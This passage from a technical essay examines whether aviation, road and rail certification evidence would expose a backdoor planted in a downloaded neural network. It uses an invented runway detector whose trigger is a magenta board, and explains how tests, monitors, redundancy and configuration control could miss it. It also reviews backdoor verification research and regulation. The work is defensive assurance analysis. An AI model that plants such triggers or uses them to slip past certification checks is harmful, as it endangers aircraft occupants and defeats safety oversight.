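| Argument required | A safety assessment and development assurance, with learning assurance proposed for networks | A safety case for automated driving under the new UN rules | A safety case, with software developed to EN 50716 |
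| Failure target | A rate per flight hour that depends on severity, down to 10⁻⁹ | A rate per hour for hardware faults; a competent and careful human driver for automated driving | A rate per hour that depends on the SIL, below 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4 |
| Learned functions in service | EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work mentions no approvals | Yes, in driver assistance and robotaxis | Mainly inspection and maintenance; obstacle detection for driverless main-line trains is still in trials |

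## Whether certification evidence would reveal a planted backdoor

Safety engineers in aviation, road transport and rail mostly look for unintentional mistakes and worn-out parts. They calculate failure rates by assuming that dangerous conditions arise by chance, but an attacker who has planted a backdoor can choose when to create one.

### An invented backdoor in the runway detector

In this hypothetical case, the maker of the runway detector downloads a free network that a stranger has already trained to find runways, then fine-tunes it on its own clean pictures. The stranger has also trained the network to shift all four predicted runway corners about 100 pixels to the left whenever it sees a magenta board with a black cross, three metres wide, beside the runway. From a kilometre away, the board spans about ten pixels in a picture 4,000 pixels wide, and the shift equals the width of a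 30-metre runway. Fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor, as it did when Gu and colleagues retrained a US traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, but suppose it survives.

Held-out tests would miss the backdoor because none of the test pictures contains the board that triggers it. The tests measure only the detector's ordinary accuracy, which the backdoor doesn't affect.

Covering the whole operational design domain (ODD) in testing would help reveal a backdoor triggered by a combination of operating conditions. Suppose the attacker had chosen one of the 15,625 combinations of the six conditions that define the domain. If the company had 100 pictures of each combination, the detector would get all 100 pictures of the chosen combination wrong, but its overall error rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. An assessor would notice the failure in a list of results for each combination,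 but not in the average. The magenta board isn't on any list of operating conditions, so this check would miss it.

Keeping whole airports out of the training set shows whether the detector has memorised airports, but it doesn't put the board into the test pictures. An independent test set matters more if a contractor has added poisoned pictures, with the corners marked in the wrong places, to the company's own collection. If the company split that collection at random, some poisoned pictures would end up in the test set, where the detector's wrong answers would count as correct. A reviewer checking the labels could spot those pictures, but couldn't check the stranger's pictures because the company doesn't have them.

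A runtime monitor that compares each picture with the training data would probably miss the board too, because the board covers only about 100 of 12 million pixels if the picture is 3,000 pixels high. The output would also pass a check that the four corners form a possible runway, because the corners all move together. Comparing the result with the aircraft's satellite position and the runway's surveyed coordinates could catch a 30-metre error, whatever its cause. But that check needs the satellite signal, and one reason to have a camera is that the signal may be unavailable.

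A second detector might also help. EASA wants applicants who duplicate a function to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. But if the company built both detectors on the same downloaded network, both would respond to the board. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this shared error, because neither detector would make it without the board.

Configuration control shows that the aircraft runs the file the engineers tested and makes it harder for someone to swap the file later, but here that file already contains the backdoor. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that even after a verifier has found a network clean, a malicious compiler can add a backdoor while preparing the network for a particular processor. Comparing the original and compiled networks on test pictures wouldn't expose this backdoor unless one of the pictures contained the trigger.

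*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes several backdoors triggered by details of the computer running the network, such as the precision of its arithmetic, rather than by the image alone. Tests on the flight hardware should expose a backdoor that shifts every output on that hardware, but they could miss one that also requires a particular pixel to be bright. The backdoors in the paper have very large weights, though, so anyone who inspected the weights would easily find them.

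### Proving that no trigger exists

A typical robustness proof covers small changes to the pixels of one image. It doesn't cover the magenta board trigger, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. A verifier could instead try to rule out every trigger of a given size.

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) checked for backdoors in networks that recognise handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixel pictures. They looked for any 3 by 3 pixel patch that makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer for every picture when placed at the same position in each. At each of the 676 possible positions, the verifier works out which pixel values could fool the network on each picture, then checks whether a single patch could fool it on all of them. Because the verifier allows for more patches than would work, it sometimes fails to clear a safe network.

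Real backdoors don't always work, so Pham and Sun also needed to rule out patches that fool most pictures. They repeatedly drew a random set of K pictures and tried to prove that no patch fools the whole set. If a patch works on a share θ of all pictures, it fools a whole set with probability

θᴷ, which is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for θ = 0.9 and K = 5.

A network with such a backdoor would therefore pass verification on at most about 41% of the sets. If a network passes on clearly more than that, it probably has no such backdoor. For one small network and one target digit, it took 95 sets to reach this conclusion. Because the test is statistical, the conclusion has a small chance of being wrong.

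In a simpler test, Pham and Sun checked 51 networks to see whether any patch could fool a network on every picture in a fixed set of up to 100. They ruled this out for 455 of the 510 pairs of network and target digit. The largest fully connected network, with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 2.9 million weights, took almost four hours per digit on average. A backdoor that works 95% of the time would fool all 100 pictures less than 1% of the time, so a network could pass this test and still have a very effective backdoor.

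They ran the more useful test, with random sets, on only six networks, each with either three layers of 10 neurons or five layers of 50. With the best settings, the test ruled out backdoors for all ten digits in three networks and for nine digits in a fourth. Ruling out backdoors that work 80% of the time was harder, and many of those tests timed out. In one network trained on clean data, the search found two patches that look like natural trojans, each working at least 80% of the time.

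The method is hard to apply to the runway detector. Pham and Sun assume a fixed patch in a fixed place, but the board grows and moves in the picture as the aircraft approaches. Even a fixed patch of 10 by 10 pixels would have nearly 12 million possible positions in the detector's pictures.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a theoretical reason why ruling out triggers is difficult. A robustness check asks whether the network behaves correctly for every input in a region. A search for triggers asks a two-part question:

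Is there a trigger T such that, for every picture x in the set, the network gives the attacker's answer to x with T added?

Wurm proved that, when each pixel of the trigger can take only certain values, this question is one level harder than checking robustness in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty. Most researchers believe the relevant levels of the hierarchy are distinct. If they are, no method can always answer the question with a manageable number of robustness checks. Unlike the theorems on undetectable backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues, the proof needs no cryptographic assumptions. But it concerns the worst case, and many real networks may be easier to check.

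Network size is a more immediate obstacle. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* puts the practical limit for verifying that a network has no backdoors at roughly 10 million parameters, and many pretrained image networks are larger.

### Security rules for aircraft and cars

In its Issue 02 guidance, EASA asks applicants to identify security risks that could affect safety, document how they will reduce them, and verify that the measures work. It suggests considering poisoning attacks, which gives an assessor grounds to ask where the downloaded network came from. EASA acknowledges that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases, so it wants systems to fail safely under an unforeseen attack.

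It gives STRIP, the filter that blends a suspect picture with clean ones, as an example of a check against poisoning before a model enters service. STRIP would be of little use for the runway detector because it needs a picture that contains the trigger, which the company doesn't have. It also measures how class probabilities vary, while the detector outputs positions.

For aircraft, EASA bases this work on its guidance AMC 20-42. The related industry standard, published as ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States, sets out a process for assessing security risks during development. These documents focus on unauthorised electronic interference with aircraft systems. The company chose to download the network, so a team looking for intruders could overlook a backdoor in it unless the team also followed EASA's advice on poisoning.

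ISO/SAE 21434, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, calls for threat analysis throughout the vehicle's life and for carmakers and suppliers to agree on who is responsible for which security work. Someone who posts a free neural network online normally has no such agreement with the companies that use it.

Part-IS, a pair of EU aviation regulations, requires organisations to run an information security management system, according to Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*. Such a system could stop an employee from altering the company's training pictures, but a company with a good system could still download a poisoned network. EASA says one regulation applies from 16 October 2025 and the other from 22 February 2026, and it lists Part-IS among the regulations that its work on AI may affect.

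### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses backdoors more directly by requiring high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. The draft European standard *prEN 18282* gives criteria for deciding whether such measures are adequate, according to its iTeh Standards catalogue entry.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains, because the Act leaves most requirements for these products to sector law. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. Other articles require the same for road vehicles and railways. The runway detector's maker therefore has to wait for aviation rules to learn what it must do about poisoning, and the rules in EASA's NPA 2025-07 are still proposals.

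*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this arrangement. It added the instruction in Article 108 to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation. The articles that amend sector laws have applied since 27 July 2026, while the high-risk requirements for products covered directly by the Act will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also lets EU countries allow real-world testing of AI in aircraft, vehicles and trains if they set up a framework for it.

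The Act's rule on suppliers would help the runway detector's maker even less. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's developer needs. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. But the rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models, so it probably doesn't cover the stranger's runway network. The supplier rule is also not among the requirements that aviation rules must take into account.

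### Supplier control or model inspection

One view is that a manufacturer that closely controls its data and suppliers doesn't need to search the finished model for backdoors. The maker of a runway detector, for example, could train its network from random weights on pictures it took and labelled itself. An outsider would then have no way to plant a backdoor, and an insider would have to get past the checks on the data. The maker would also not have to rely on backdoor detectors, which often do badly on unfamiliar models.

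Training a network from scratch lowers its accuracy or requires more data. In Valentin and colleagues' study of a similar runway detector, the network with no earlier training was clearly less accurate than the pretrained one. Training from scratch also leaves some risk, because an insider could add poisoned pictures whose labels look correct.

Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team (people who attack a system to test it) or a certification body test AI models before organisations use them in critical systems. They argue that no single organisation can fully vet all the outside data and models it relies on. They ran a programme to develop model inspection and, unsurprisingly, favour it, but they don't present it as sufficient and also recommend careful data sourcing, provenance checks, input filters and monitoring in service.

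The company could give an inspector of the runway detector the network's weights, clean pictures and perhaps dozens of similar networks for comparison, which is more than most buyers of a downloaded model get. The inspector could search for patches that move the predicted runway corners, which ordinary accuracy tests don't do. But most published scanners work on classifiers or object detectors, so someone would first have to adapt one to a network that outputs corner positions.

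Natural trojans would be less of a problem here than in the TrojAI contests. If a board beside the runway moves the predicted corners by 30 metres, the detector is unsafe whether or not anyone planted the weakness. A clean scan is harder to interpret, because a scanner misses some backdoors and would probably miss more if attackers tested their networks on it first.

Controlling data and suppliers is the stronger protection when a company can do it. It can't do so for a network trained by a stranger, and the usual certification evidence doesn't make up for that lack of control. Authorities therefore have good reason to require independent inspection when an applicant can't show how a component was trained. For functions at levels A and B, refusing such components would be safer, because a clean scan is too weak as evidence that a catastrophic or hazardous failure is sufficiently unlikely.
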